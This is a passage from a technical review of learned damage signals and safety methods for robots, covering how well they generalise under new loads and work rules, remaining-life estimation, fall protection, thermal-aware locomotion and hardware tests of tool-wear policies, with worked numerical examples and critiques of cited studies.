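Suppose the signal is proportional to torque, while the rate of gear damage grows with the cube of torque. If the torque rises by 25 per cent, so does the signal, but the damage rate rises by 95 per cent, because 1.25³ = 1.95. With an exponent of 9, the damage rate becomes about 7.5 times as high. A penalty that matched the damage at the old torque would then cover only 64 per cent of it with an exponent of 3, and 17 per cent with an exponent of 9.

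Good results during training do not rule out errors under new loads. Between 95 and 105 N m, a straight line fits the cubic damage curve to within 1 per cent. At 125 N m, the same line is 10 per cent too low, and at 200 N m it gives half the true damage rate.

For the sigmoid units in the evolved array, the error depends on where the new load falls on the curve. The earlier unit had a gain of 10 and a threshold of 0.5. If its input rises by 25 per cent from 0.4, its output increases by 86 per cent, close to the 95 per cent rise in damage. The same percentage rise from 0.7 increases the output by only 11 per cent.

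### Three knee conditions in the training mix

Maass and colleagues evolved their array on a mixture of three simulated conditions: a normal knee, a knee with an injured anterior cruciate ligament, and a knee with an overloaded meniscus, the pad of cartilage that cushions the joint. The ligament injury makes the joint less stable and raises stress and shear. They then evaluated the array on the same three conditions and describe this as a test of generalisation. The experiment can show that one array works for all three conditions, but not that it works for a new one.

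The group ran five tests for each condition at each of four ages. The only numerical result it reports is the change in CAT with age, which was between 0.005 and 0.012. It reports that CAT levels and task performance differed between the conditions, but not by how much, and it gives no damage totals or missed warnings for any condition. In the appendix's experiment with 500,000 training steps, the array's CAT rose by 0.82 between ages 20 and 80, about 70 times the largest change in these tests.

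The paper gives false-alarm rates for two reduced versions of the system, 0.553 without memory and 0.555 without the predictive component, but doesn't define a false alarm. Each rate is about 0.05 above that version's average CAT and has exactly the same standard deviation as the CAT. The rates may therefore be the CAT plus a constant, not a count of alarms that the group checked against damage.

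A better test would evolve the sensors and train the policy on two conditions, test them on the third, and repeat this for each condition. According to the paper, one evolutionary search takes three to six hours on an ordinary processor, so three would take 9 to 18 hours. The group acknowledges that its sensors may not generalise to other movements or injuries and that "broader validation is required".

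### New work rules and output requirements

A signal can also become harmful when the loads stay the same but the work rules change. In Maass's simulation of floor layers, the signal with memory added 4.38 years to the average career. Maass then capped the share of time each worker could spend laying floors at the share measured among real floor layers. Under this cap, the signal shortened the average career by 1.02 years, and 43.6 per cent of workers had shorter careers with it than without it.

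The cap already protects workers who have no signal, so the signal has less to add. The paper does not explain why the effect becomes negative rather than only smaller. One possible reason is that workers with the signal cut back even further and fall below the trade's minimum output sooner.

Maass reports this result but does not adopt the cap in his main experiment. He argues that real floor layers limit their kneeling partly because they feel pain, so the cap would give a simulated worker who feels nothing the benefits of pain. That is a reasonable choice for studying how much pain benefits one person. But a factory may already limit how many heavy lifts a robot makes, and the robot's signal has to work under that limit. Maass concludes that a model of the body is not needed where a rule caps exposure, but his result is less favourable than that, because the signal shortened careers.

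Output requirements can have an even larger effect. In a version of the simulation where the knee can also tear suddenly, Maass varied the minimum output and the value of gentler work, with 5,000 workers for each setting. These are the average changes in career length, in years, from a fixed protective rule that uses the signal and memory:

| Value of gentler work, relative to kneeling work | Minimum output 40 | Minimum output 50 | Minimum output 60 |
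|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +10.1 | +11.8 | −9.9 |
| 84% | +10.1 | +11.8 | +13.9 |
| 100% | +10.1 | +11.8 | +13.9 |

The top right cell uses the same signal and rule as the other cells, but workers who avoid kneeling there cannot produce enough to keep their jobs, and only 6 per cent gain working years from the signal. This result contradicts Maass's statement that the work-rule test was the first configuration in the paper in which anyone lost working years.

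The signal held up better when Maass changed how much a worn knee limits bending, without adjusting the rule's ceiling for each setting. It lengthened careers by an average of 1.47 years when severe wear removed 8 degrees of bending, and by 4.81 years when severe wear removed 27 degrees. No worker lost working years in any of the 15 combinations of severity and specialisation, though average output fell in the mildest setting with the usual mix of work. The gain also stayed between 4.4 and 5.8 years when Maass varied the steepness of the signal's rise with wear more than threefold.

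He also trained policies in a world with milder wear and tested them in the standard one. Compared with training in the standard world, this shortened careers by 0.58 years without the signal and by 0.42 years with it. This is the closest either study comes to testing a policy under conditions withheld from training, and it suggests that the signal offsets a small part of the loss caused by the mismatch. But if "milder" again means that wear removes less bending, the experiment changed the effects of wear, not the loads that cause it.

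### A signal scale taken from another machine

Designers also have to choose the signal's scale, or how large a reading a given amount of harm produces. In the earlier example, the lifting arm keeps its average felt cost below 0.38 by spending 56 per cent of its time on the high shelf and the rest sorting parcels. If a scale taken from another machine makes every reading 1.5 times as high, the arm spends 31 per cent of its time on the high shelf, and its earnings fall from about 82 to 72 points a month. If the readings are too low by the same factor, the arm spends 94 per cent of its time there and wears out faster.

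Maass proves a related result for a penalty on the signal. If a machine can only choose between heavy and light work, a range of scales leads to the best choice. But if it can adjust its load continuously, as in his main simulations, only one scale gives the best load. A higher scale makes the machine too cautious, and a lower one protects it too little.

The paper uses the rover as its example of a borrowed scale and says that three quarters of what the rover "appears to pay" comes from the scale imported from the knee. If "pay" refers to the signal's benefit, about three quarters of the rover's apparent gain is due to the knee's scale and not to information about the rover's own condition. But the same sentence discusses excessive caution, so "pay" could also refer to what the rover gives up for protection. The paper doesn't say whether the share applies to the rover's full gain of 195.8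 months or to the 14.6 months that the signal added beyond blind caution. It also omits the results for the different scales, so readers cannot check the figure.

### Safety critics under changed dynamics

A safety critic, which learns from past violations to predict future ones, can fail when a payload changes how the robot moves. Suppose an arm and its box have a moving mass of 20 kg, travel at 1 metre per second and can brake with a force of 100 N, so they need 10 cm to stop. If a heavier box raises the moving mass to 25 kg, they need 12.5 cm. If the critic learned with the lighter box that it is safe to start braking 11 cm from a wall, the arm will hit the wall when it does so with the heavier box.

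*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that work on robustness mainly measures reward and leaves safety constraints under changed conditions "largely unexplored". The paper studies diabetes treatment in patients whose bodies respond differently from those in training. It reports that a predictive shield, which checks the policy's actions before they take effect, improved measures of clinical safety without retraining. This is encouraging for robots, but unlike glucose levels, gear wear does not provide feedback within hours.

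Ju and colleagues trained their fall-predicting critic on a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground, with randomised simulation settings, and tested it on uneven ground with stronger pushes than in training. The predicted safety still dropped before failures. The robot also succeeded more often than one trained with ordinary PPO, and this advantage was larger on uneven ground than on flat ground when random noise disturbed its actions. It succeeded less often as the pushes became more frequent.

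The group compared two ways for the critic to judge an action. One version uses the simulator's standard model to predict the robot's next state. If the robot differs from that model, for example because it carries a load, the prediction is wrong and the correction may be too. The other version learns the effects of actions directly from recorded movements. The group found that this version generalised better, but it can still be wrong when the robot carries a payload that was absent from the recordings. The listed test changes covered terrain, pushes and noise, but not payload.

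### Remaining life under new operating conditions

Engineers also train estimators to predict a machine's remaining useful life from its sensor readings. These estimators can fail under a new load even if they measure the present wear correctly. Suppose an estimator learns from gearboxes working at 100 N m that a certain vibration level means 500,000 lifts remain. At 125 N m, a gearbox with the same wear has only 256,000 lifts left if damage grows with the cube of torque, and 67,000 if it grows with the ninth power.

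*Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (2026) describes a similar problem in aircraft fleets. Degradation differs systematically between aircraft, so the same health reading can correspond to different remaining lives, even for compressors of the same design. An aircraft in use has not failed yet, so engineers do not have its full history to correct the estimator. The paper leaves open whether early readings from that aircraft contain enough information to do so.

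NASA's simulated turbofan data include one set of engines that run under a single operating condition and another set that run under six. Researchers can train an estimator on the first set and test it on the second. But the training engines in both sets run until they fail. If researchers adapt the estimator using complete histories from the second set, they give it information that they couldn't get from a machine that is still running.

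*Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2025) surveys domain adaptation, a group of methods for adapting an estimator to a new condition. Many of these methods train a network to convert readings from the old and new conditions into similar internal features. This helps if the new condition changes only the readings, for example by making every engine vibrate more. If the new condition also changes how fast the machine wears, making the features similar can discard load information that the estimator needs.

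### When the order of loads matters

Miner's rule and rainflow counting both ignore the order of load cycles, as *Probabilistic characterization of the effect of transient stochastic loads* (2020) points out. A simulator that uses these methods can therefore miscalculate the damage when a robot moves from light work to heavy work, even if it has exact data for every load.

*Progressive Damage Modelling and Fatigue Life Prediction of Plain-weave Composite Laminates* (2021) reports such an effect in woven composite sheets with impact damage. The sheets failed before the Miner total reached 1 when low loads came first, but lasted past 1 when high loads came first. The paper links this to two kinds of damage. High loads mainly break fibres, while low loads often damage the material between them, and starting with high loads slows the damage between fibres.

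Suppose a part can survive 1,000,000 light lifts or 125,000 heavy ones. After 500,000 light lifts, it should survive another 62,500 heavy lifts under Miner's rule. If the part actually fails at a Miner total of 0.8 instead of 1, it can survive only 37,500. A robot that switches to heavier boxes halfway through its life could therefore fail earlier than expected from its damage record.

The order of loads matters only for some materials and models. *Survival probability of structures under fatigue* (2024) shows that, under certain assumptions, Miner's rule gives the correct failure quantile for any sequence of loads. For example, if the load-life curve gives the number of cycles by which 10 per cent of parts have failed, the rule predicts when 10 per cent will fail under a changing load. The paper's model attributes differences in lifetime entirely to the parts' initial condition. The composite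 results show that a single damage total can be inadequate when different loads cause different kinds of damage, but not how large the effect would be in a steel gear.

More detailed models can account for load order. *A non-linear damage accumulation fatigue model for predicting strain life* (2012) compares predictions with tests on stainless steel and aluminium. It notes that such models are more accurate than Miner's rule but need a lot of experimental data. Maass's care robot and rover wear according to Miner's rule, so his results for them cannot show whether a signal would still work if load order mattered.

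### Randomised simulation

Researchers often prepare a policy for new conditions by varying the simulator's settings during training, which is called *domain randomisation*. Training on lifting loads between 50 and 200 N m can fit the signal to the way damage rises more steeply as load increases over that range. This would correct much of the error from training only between 95 and 105 N m.

Training on more varied loads does not correct a damage law that is the same in every simulation. If every simulated gearbox has a damage exponent of 3, the policy will not be prepared for a real gearbox with an exponent of 9. Varying the exponent helps only if the policy can infer it from the readings. If exponents of 3 and 9 are equally likely and the policy cannot tell them apart, its best estimate of the damage rate at 25 per cent more torque is the average of the two possible rates, which is 4.7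 times the old rate. This is 2.4 times the true rate for the gearbox with an exponent of 3 and 37 per cent below the true rate for the other.

Randomisation also had limits for the four-legged robot. Ju and colleagues trained their ordinary PPO baseline with standard domain randomisation, but its success rate still collapsed when its actions were disturbed by random noise, even at low rates. Performance declined more gradually under random pushes.

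*From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (2025), a review of machine-health methods, notes that collecting labelled data for every future operating condition is often too expensive or impossible. It describes methods that create more varied training data or teach a model to adapt from a little data. One method for tool wear splits its data into several parts, pre-trains a model across them and then fine-tunes it. Fine-tuning a model for a robot's gears would still require some wear measurements at the new load.

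### Uncertainty estimates

Engineers can use disagreement within an ensemble as a sign that a load is unfamiliar. In the four-legged robot's tests, the critics' outputs differed more under conditions outside the training data. A lifting arm could respond to such a sign by slowing down or requesting an inspection.

However, models with the same flaw can make the same wrong prediction. If five models fit a straight line to damage at loads between 95 and 105 N m, all five will predict about 1.75 times the old damage rate at 125 N m. The true multiple is 1.95 if damage rises with the third power of load and 7.5 if it rises with the ninth.

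The benefit also depends on how the controller responds to disagreement. Ju and colleagues correct a risky action by adding

a × max(0, c − a·u) / (‖a‖² + σ²/λ)

Here u is the proposed action, a describes how predicted safety changes with the action, c is the required contribution to safety, σ is the disagreement among the critics, and λ sets how strongly the method penalises falling short of c. In the earlier example with a = 2, c = 1 and u = 0.2, the robot raises the command by 0.3 when the critics agree. If they disagree enough that σ²/λ = 4, it raises the command by 0.15.

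The correction therefore weakens as uncertainty grows. This prevents an unreliable critic from making large changes, but it also reduces protection in unfamiliar conditions. The critic's pessimistic safety estimate partly compensates, because disagreement can lower it and trigger corrections sooner. For slow wear, reducing the load under uncertainty would usually be safer, as long as the robot can still meet its minimum output.

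### Recalibration

Engineers can also measure the damage rate at the new load and rescale the signal to match. If a signal proportional to torque gives 1.25 at 125 N m and the true relative damage is 1.95, they can multiply the signal by 1.56. This corrects it only at 125 N m. At 150 N m, the rescaled signal gives 2.34, which is 31 per cent below the true value of 3.38, and at the original 100 N m it overstates damage by 56 per cent.

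If damage follows a power law, engineers can estimate the exponent from damage rates at two loads and correct the whole curve. But extending the curve beyond those loads magnifies small measurement errors. Suppose the true exponent is 3. A 10 per cent error in the measured ratio of damage rates at 125 and 100 N m would change the estimated exponent to about 2.5 or 3.4. The predicted damage rate at 200 N m would then be 5.8 or 10.8 times the rate at 100 N m, rather than 8 times.

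Engineers can measure these rates on other gearboxes of the same model, but the arm in use may resist wear differently. Recalibration also has to include the decision rule. If a work rule now limits kneeling, or gentler work no longer produces enough to keep the job, correcting the signal's scale would not adjust the floor layer's controller to that change.

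## Tests on physical robots

Checking a damage signal on a real machine requires measuring how much damage the machine has suffered, which is slow and expensive. Most hardware tests therefore measure something easier, such as motor temperature or the force of a fall. The best evidence that a learned policy can extend working life comes from a robot that wears out cheap plastic tools.

### What changes outside the simulator

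Friction and backlash in a real gearbox are difficult to model. Suppose a lift puts 100 N m on the gear teeth, but the motor needs another 10 N m to overcome friction that the simulator omits. A controller that estimates damage from motor current would calculate a load of 110 N m and, if damage grows with the cube of torque, overestimate the damage by 33 per cent. Ignoring backlash can lead to an underestimate. If the teeth cross the gap and strike with a brief peak of 130 N m, the damage is 2.2 times what a simulator without backlash would compute.

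Sensors also drift, and dividing later readings by the first ones cancels only an error that stays the same. If a torque sensor gains 1 per cent of its original reading every month, it reads 12 per cent too high after a year, and the controller cannot distinguish this drift from the effect of a stiffening gearbox. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identified six causes of falls in experiments with a humanoid robot, including sensor errors, delays in the control system, and differences between the real robot and the model used in training.

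Individual machines also differ, so a test needs more of them. Suppose a new policy makes gearboxes last 50 per cent longer, and wear resistance varies as much as in Maass's simulated population. Engineers would need about 16 gearboxes for each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain. At 5,500 lifts a day, wearing out all 32 would take about 12 years on a single test rig. With only three gearboxes per policy, chance alone could make one group last up to 1.9 times as long as the other.

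Even then, engineers would learn only when each gearbox failed. They can open a gearbox earlier to inspect the teeth, but this interrupts the work, and reassembly can change how the gears mesh. Neither method provides the step-by-step record of the damage state D that a simulator keeps.

Researchers therefore use several kinds of test, which support different conclusions:

| Result | What it can show | What it leaves open |
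|---|---|---|
| Lower measured load | The policy reduces force or torque where the sensor is | How much longer the part will last, and whether another part now carries the load |
| Lower temperature | The motors stay further from overheating | Wear on gears and bearings |
| Fewer breakages | The policy prevents damage that stops the robot | Damage that has not yet caused a failure |
| Longer life to failure | The part lasts longer in this task | How the damage built up, and whether the gain holds in other tasks |

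A count of avoided collisions, as in Recovery RL's test on a surgical robot, is further removed from wear than any of these.

### Learning to spare a tool

Wu and colleagues measured how long tools lasted before they failed. They trained a UR5e, an industrial robot arm, to push a 2 kg cylinder across a carpet with a tool, and to press down a door handle with a tool and pull the door open. The policy receives only positions and angles, so the tool's wear is hidden from it.

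The reward starts from D, the Miner's-rule damage that the simulated stresses of one run do to the most damaged piece of the tool. The tool can then repeat the run η more times:

η = 1/D − 1

A run with D = 0.001 leaves 999 more runs, and a run with half that damage leaves 1,999.

Turning η into a reward is harder than it looks, because nobody knows in advance how long a tool can last. The group tested a fixed formula, 1 − 1/η, which gives the two runs rewards of 0.9990 and 0.9995. Doubling the tool's life therefore adds only 0.0005 to the reward, and policies trained with this formula improved little. The group's main method instead compares each run with recent ones:

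R_life = (η − η_low) / (η_high − η_low)

The limits η_low and η_high follow the 5th and 95th percentiles of the last 500 successful runs. If these limits are 500 and 2,500, the same two runs earn 0.25 and 0.75. The limits rise as the policy improves, so the robot has to keep finding gentler methods to earn a high reward. To prevent sudden jumps in the reward, the program moves each limit only a fifth of the way to its new value after a run.

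The program can compute the tool's life only after a run ends, but an early choice of grip or contact point may have caused most of the damage. It therefore also assigns part of the final reward to earlier actions. In the pushing task, this share falls by 5 per cent for each step before the end, so an action 20 steps before the end receives 36 per cent of the final reward.

In simulated pushing, four tools lasted between 1.33 and 8.01 times as long under the gentler policy as under a policy that learned only the task. In door opening, two tools lasted 4.61 and 6.49 times as long. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 12.54, which is higher than any of these detailed results. The gentler policy pushed the cylinder about as accurately as the task-only policy, and both opened the door every time.

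The group then printed two of the tools in plastic, added small notches so that they would break sooner, and had the physical arm repeat each task. The table gives the average number of successful runs before a tool broke, with standard deviations over three trials:

| Task | Tool | Task-only policy | Policy with life reward | Gain on real tools | Gain in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 1 | 844 ± 46 | 1,682 ± 88 | 1.99 times | 1.33 to 8.01 times over four tools |
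| Pushing | 2 | 281 ± 48 | Over 900 | Over 3 times | As above |
| Door opening | 1 | 611 ± 11 | Over 1,900 | Over 3 times | 4.61 times |
| Door opening | 2 | 522 ± 18 | 824 ± 86 | 1.57 times | 6.49 times |

In the two cells marked "over", the group stopped before any tool broke, so the true gains are unknown. The arm performed about 22,700 successful runs in total. Three trials per cell are enough here because tools used in the same way broke after similar numbers of runs, with standard deviations between 2 and 17 per cent of the averages. Three would be too few for gearboxes that vary as much as Maass's simulated bodies. The paper describes repeated trials, not repeated training, so the results may not show how much the gain varies from one trained policy to the next.

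The simulation was better at predicting where tools would break than how long they would last. In the pushing task, the tools broke close to where the stress analysis predicted the shortest life. But with the second tool in the door task, the real gain in lifespan was only about a quarter of the simulated gain.

The notches may explain part of this difference. Small errors in stress also have a large effect on predicted life. If life falls with the sixth power of stress, for example, cutting stress by 27 per cent makes a tool last about 6.5 times as long, while cutting it by 7 per cent makes it last only about 1.6 times as long.

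The policy cannot adapt as a tool weakens, so Wu and colleagues suggest adding a second controller that would choose among several trained policies based on estimated wear. They did not build this controller, which would need a way to estimate stress on the real machine.

### Walking without overheating

Temperature is much easier to test than wear, because many robot motors already have a temperature sensor and a test takes hours instead of months. A motor also cools down afterwards, so researchers can use the same robot again.

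The strongest results come from Ségas and colleagues. Their Go2 policy never observes temperature, although the robot's own sensors measured it in the hardware tests. The average error of their thermal model was at most 1.25 °C in each of 21 test runs, which included loads of up to 10 kg. Some runs used a second robot, which directly tests whether the model's estimates carry over to another unit, though two robots are a small sample.

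Besides the flat-ground test with a 5 kg load, the group ran the Go2 unloaded around a factory circuit with a steep staircase, a ramp and sharp turns. With the ordinary policy, the robot overheated after 111 minutes and 25 laps. With the new policy, it completed 47 laps in 193 minutes before its battery ran out, and its hottest motor reached 64 °C, 22 degrees below the shutdown temperature. As on flat ground, the paper reports one run for each policy.

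The hardware tests leave out an important comparison with a policy that the group trained in simulation using a simple penalty on squared torque. In simulation with a 5 kg load, that policy's hottest motor would eventually reach 80 °C, compared with 72 °C for the thermal policy and 131 °C for the ordinary one. Since 80 °C is below the Go2's limit of about 86 °C, the simpler policy might also have walked until the battery was empty. The thermal policy would still have had a larger safety margin, which matters because the physical robot's hottest motor was heading for a temperature 4.6 degrees above the simulated value when it carried the load.

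Besides adding the thermal penalty, the group removed three other terms from the new policy's reward, including one that controlled body height, and the robot learned to walk on straighter legs. On flat ground it used 142 watts instead of 244, so the battery lasted longer too. A straighter leg needs less torque at the knee, which probably reduces gear fatigue there, but the group did not measure wear.

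*Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* takes the opposite approach and gives the policy the measured temperature of all 12 motors. The reward penalises the policy when a motor heats up faster than a permitted rate, which shrinks to zero as the motor approaches 60 °C. On a Unitree A1, a smaller four-legged robot, the ordinary policy overheated a front knee motor after about 7 minutes with a 3 kg load. The new policy kept every motor below the limit for more than 26 minutes, until the battery ran out.

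The paper shows one run for each policy, and the motors started at different temperatures, which could matter a good deal outdoors. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues, 2026) describes outdoor runs in which the motors of a Go2 with wheels on its legs started at 30 to 46 °C. A warm start could therefore partly explain the A1's early shutdown, but not why the new policy's motors stayed below the limit for the rest of the battery's charge.

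During one run, the wheeled robot's wheels also became entangled with those of another robot, and its motors heated up sharply as they kept pushing. Few designers would think to simulate this load. A policy that reads temperature could respond to the heating, but the Go2 policy of Ségas and colleagues could not, although it might react to the change in movement.

### Protecting fragile parts in a fall

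A fall can do more damage in a second than weeks of walking, so researchers also train humanoid robots to land gently. Meng and colleagues tested SafeFall on a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. In simulation, SafeFall detects an unavoidable fall an average of 0.41 seconds before impact, then switches to its landing policy.

The landing policy learns from a penalty on contact forces, which counts a force on the head or hands 1,000 times as heavily as the same force on a shoulder. Loads above a joint's rated capacity add further penalties. The simulator computes these forces, but the policy receives only the robot's orientation and movement, so it has no access to the damage measures during a real fall.

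The abstract of Meng and colleagues reports 68.3 per cent lower contact forces and 78.4 per cent lower joint torques. Both figures come from simulation and compare the new policy with a robot that keeps trying to walk as it falls. The hardware test uses a better baseline, in which the robot relaxes its joints and lets them resist movement like shock absorbers. The comparison looks quite different with that baseline:

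| Peak value | Keeps trying to walk | Relaxed joints | New policy | Reduction compared with relaxed joints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint torque, simulated | 613 N m | 304 N m | 132 N m | 57% |
| Contact force, simulated | 4,036 N | 3,138 N | 1,279 N | 59% |
| Impulse, simulated | 426 N s | 220 N s | 181 N s | 18% |
| Impulse, physical robot | – | 367 N s | 286 N s | 22% |

Impulse is force multiplied by how long it acts. The physical result agrees fairly well with the simulated reduction in impulse, although the simulator measured impulse over a single time step and the motion-capture system measured it over a tenth of a second. The group does not say how many falls the physical result is based on.

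The result is also weak evidence about breakage, because two landings with the same impulse can have very different peak forces. A robot that lands on its elbows and rolls spreads the impulse over more time than one that lands on its head. The 22 per cent reduction may therefore understate the protection, but confirming the much larger reductions in simulation would require measuring force on the real robot.

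A simulator can also produce false contact forces. According to Meng and colleagues, the simplified shapes of neighbouring body parts can overlap slightly, and the physics program then computes enormous forces between them. Meng and colleagues exclude these forces from the penalty. *Robot Crash Course* (Strauch, Müller and colleagues, 2025) limits contact forces to 10,000 newtons during training for a similar reason. Without such corrections, a policy could learn to avoid collisions that never happen on a real robot.

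A plausible reward can also teach a harmful way to fall. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025) first rewarded a simulated G1 for bracing with its arms. The robot learned to push its arms straight against the ground, which would probably have broken a real robot's joints. After they added penalties on contact forces, torques and joints hitting their limits, it learned to form a triangle with its arms that spreads the impact over several joints. They report that the new policy transferred to a physical robot, but their comparisons of damage measures come from simulation.

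Strauch and colleagues used real damage to design their reward. Earlier experiments with their two-legged robot had damaged the head most often, followed by the shoulders and elbows, so they gave the head a weight of 4, the shoulders 3, the elbows 2, and the pelvis and legs 1. The robot then fell without damage in physical tests, which the group describes as a qualitative demonstration.

A few harmless falls are weak evidence, however. If a robot survives ten falls, its risk of breaking in each one could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Damage from falls can also accumulate. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly dropped robot joints from 1 metre onto concrete. Unprotected joints jammed or deformed after about 20 drops, while joints covered with a soft material that stiffens on impact still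 worked after more than 40. If the group had stopped after ten drops, it would probably have found no difference between the two.

Wang and colleagues also ran 1,300 simulated falls to find where a humanoid needs padding, and the impact points matched the damage on scrapped robots. A padded 42 kg humanoid then survived repeated falls, including drops from 3 metres. The group trained a policy to land on the padded areas too, but the joint tests involve no policy. These tests are good evidence for the padding, which some of the researchers' colleagues at the robot company ENGINEAI helped to develop. They also show how many impacts a test of a falling policy might need.

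Most of this work concerns flat ground. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their method is unreliable on stairs and ledges, where falls are often worst. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) adds a depth camera so the policy can adapt to the surrounding terrain, and demonstrates the policy on a real humanoid.

### Artificial pain reflexes

Some robots react to contact with a reflex modelled on human pain. *An Artificial Robot Nervous System* (Kuehn and Haddadin, 2017) proposed an influential version. Artificial neurons in its model of a robot skin turn a collision into a series of pulses, and the severity of the simulated pain determines the robot's reflex.

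Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026), in *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, tested three such reflexes on a UR10e arm covered with ten pressure pads. Their controller converts a rise in pressure into a "pain gain" between 0 and 1. The gain is zero below 6 hectopascals, reaches 0.35 at 12 and stays at 1 from 20 upwards. The reflexes respond as follows:

| Reflex | How the arm moves |
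|---|---|
| Uniform | Turns four joints by the same fixed angles, wherever the contact is |
| Location-dependent | Turns different joints depending on the contact point and the gain, as in human reflexes |
| Cartesian | Moves the touched pad directly away from the contact, faster at a higher gain |

Fifteen people each tried all three reflexes, touching the arm at least ten times per reflex. They rated the uniform reflex highest for likeability and for resembling a living being, and more of them chose it as the safest-feeling reflex than either of the others. The researchers attribute this to its predictability. The Cartesian reflex was voted the most appropriate reaction to touch, by a margin of one vote.

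Babayeva and colleagues did not measure damage, so the ratings do not show which reflex protects the robot best. In some positions, the uniform and location-dependent reflexes could move the touched pad towards the contact. The pressure readings also depend on contact area, the place touched and the arm's speed, so two equally forceful touches can produce different gains.

These reflexes involve no learning and keep no record of wear. After withdrawing, the arm returns to its previous position and resumes the same task. That is sensible after an accidental touch, but an arm that responded to gear wear in this way would return to the work that caused it, as the simulated floor layer without lasting memory did.

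### No physical test of the learned signals

Maass counts Kuehn and Haddadin's work among the research closest in spirit to his own, but the experiments in both of his 2026 studies ran in simulation. The single-life study uses real measurements only in its settings, such as the published rates of cartilage loss used for the knee. The physical tests above support the general idea that policies can learn to reduce harmful loads, but they do not test the CAT or the benefit of remembering past damage signals.

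Such a test could use printed plastic parts like those of Wu and colleagues, rather than gearboxes that take months to fail, with a strain gauge to provide the signal. Researchers would have to make some parts weaker in ways the controller could not know in advance, because parts of the same design vary so little that a fixed schedule could achieve most of the possible gain without a sensor. They could then compare the signal with the best such schedule by counting how many runs each part survives.
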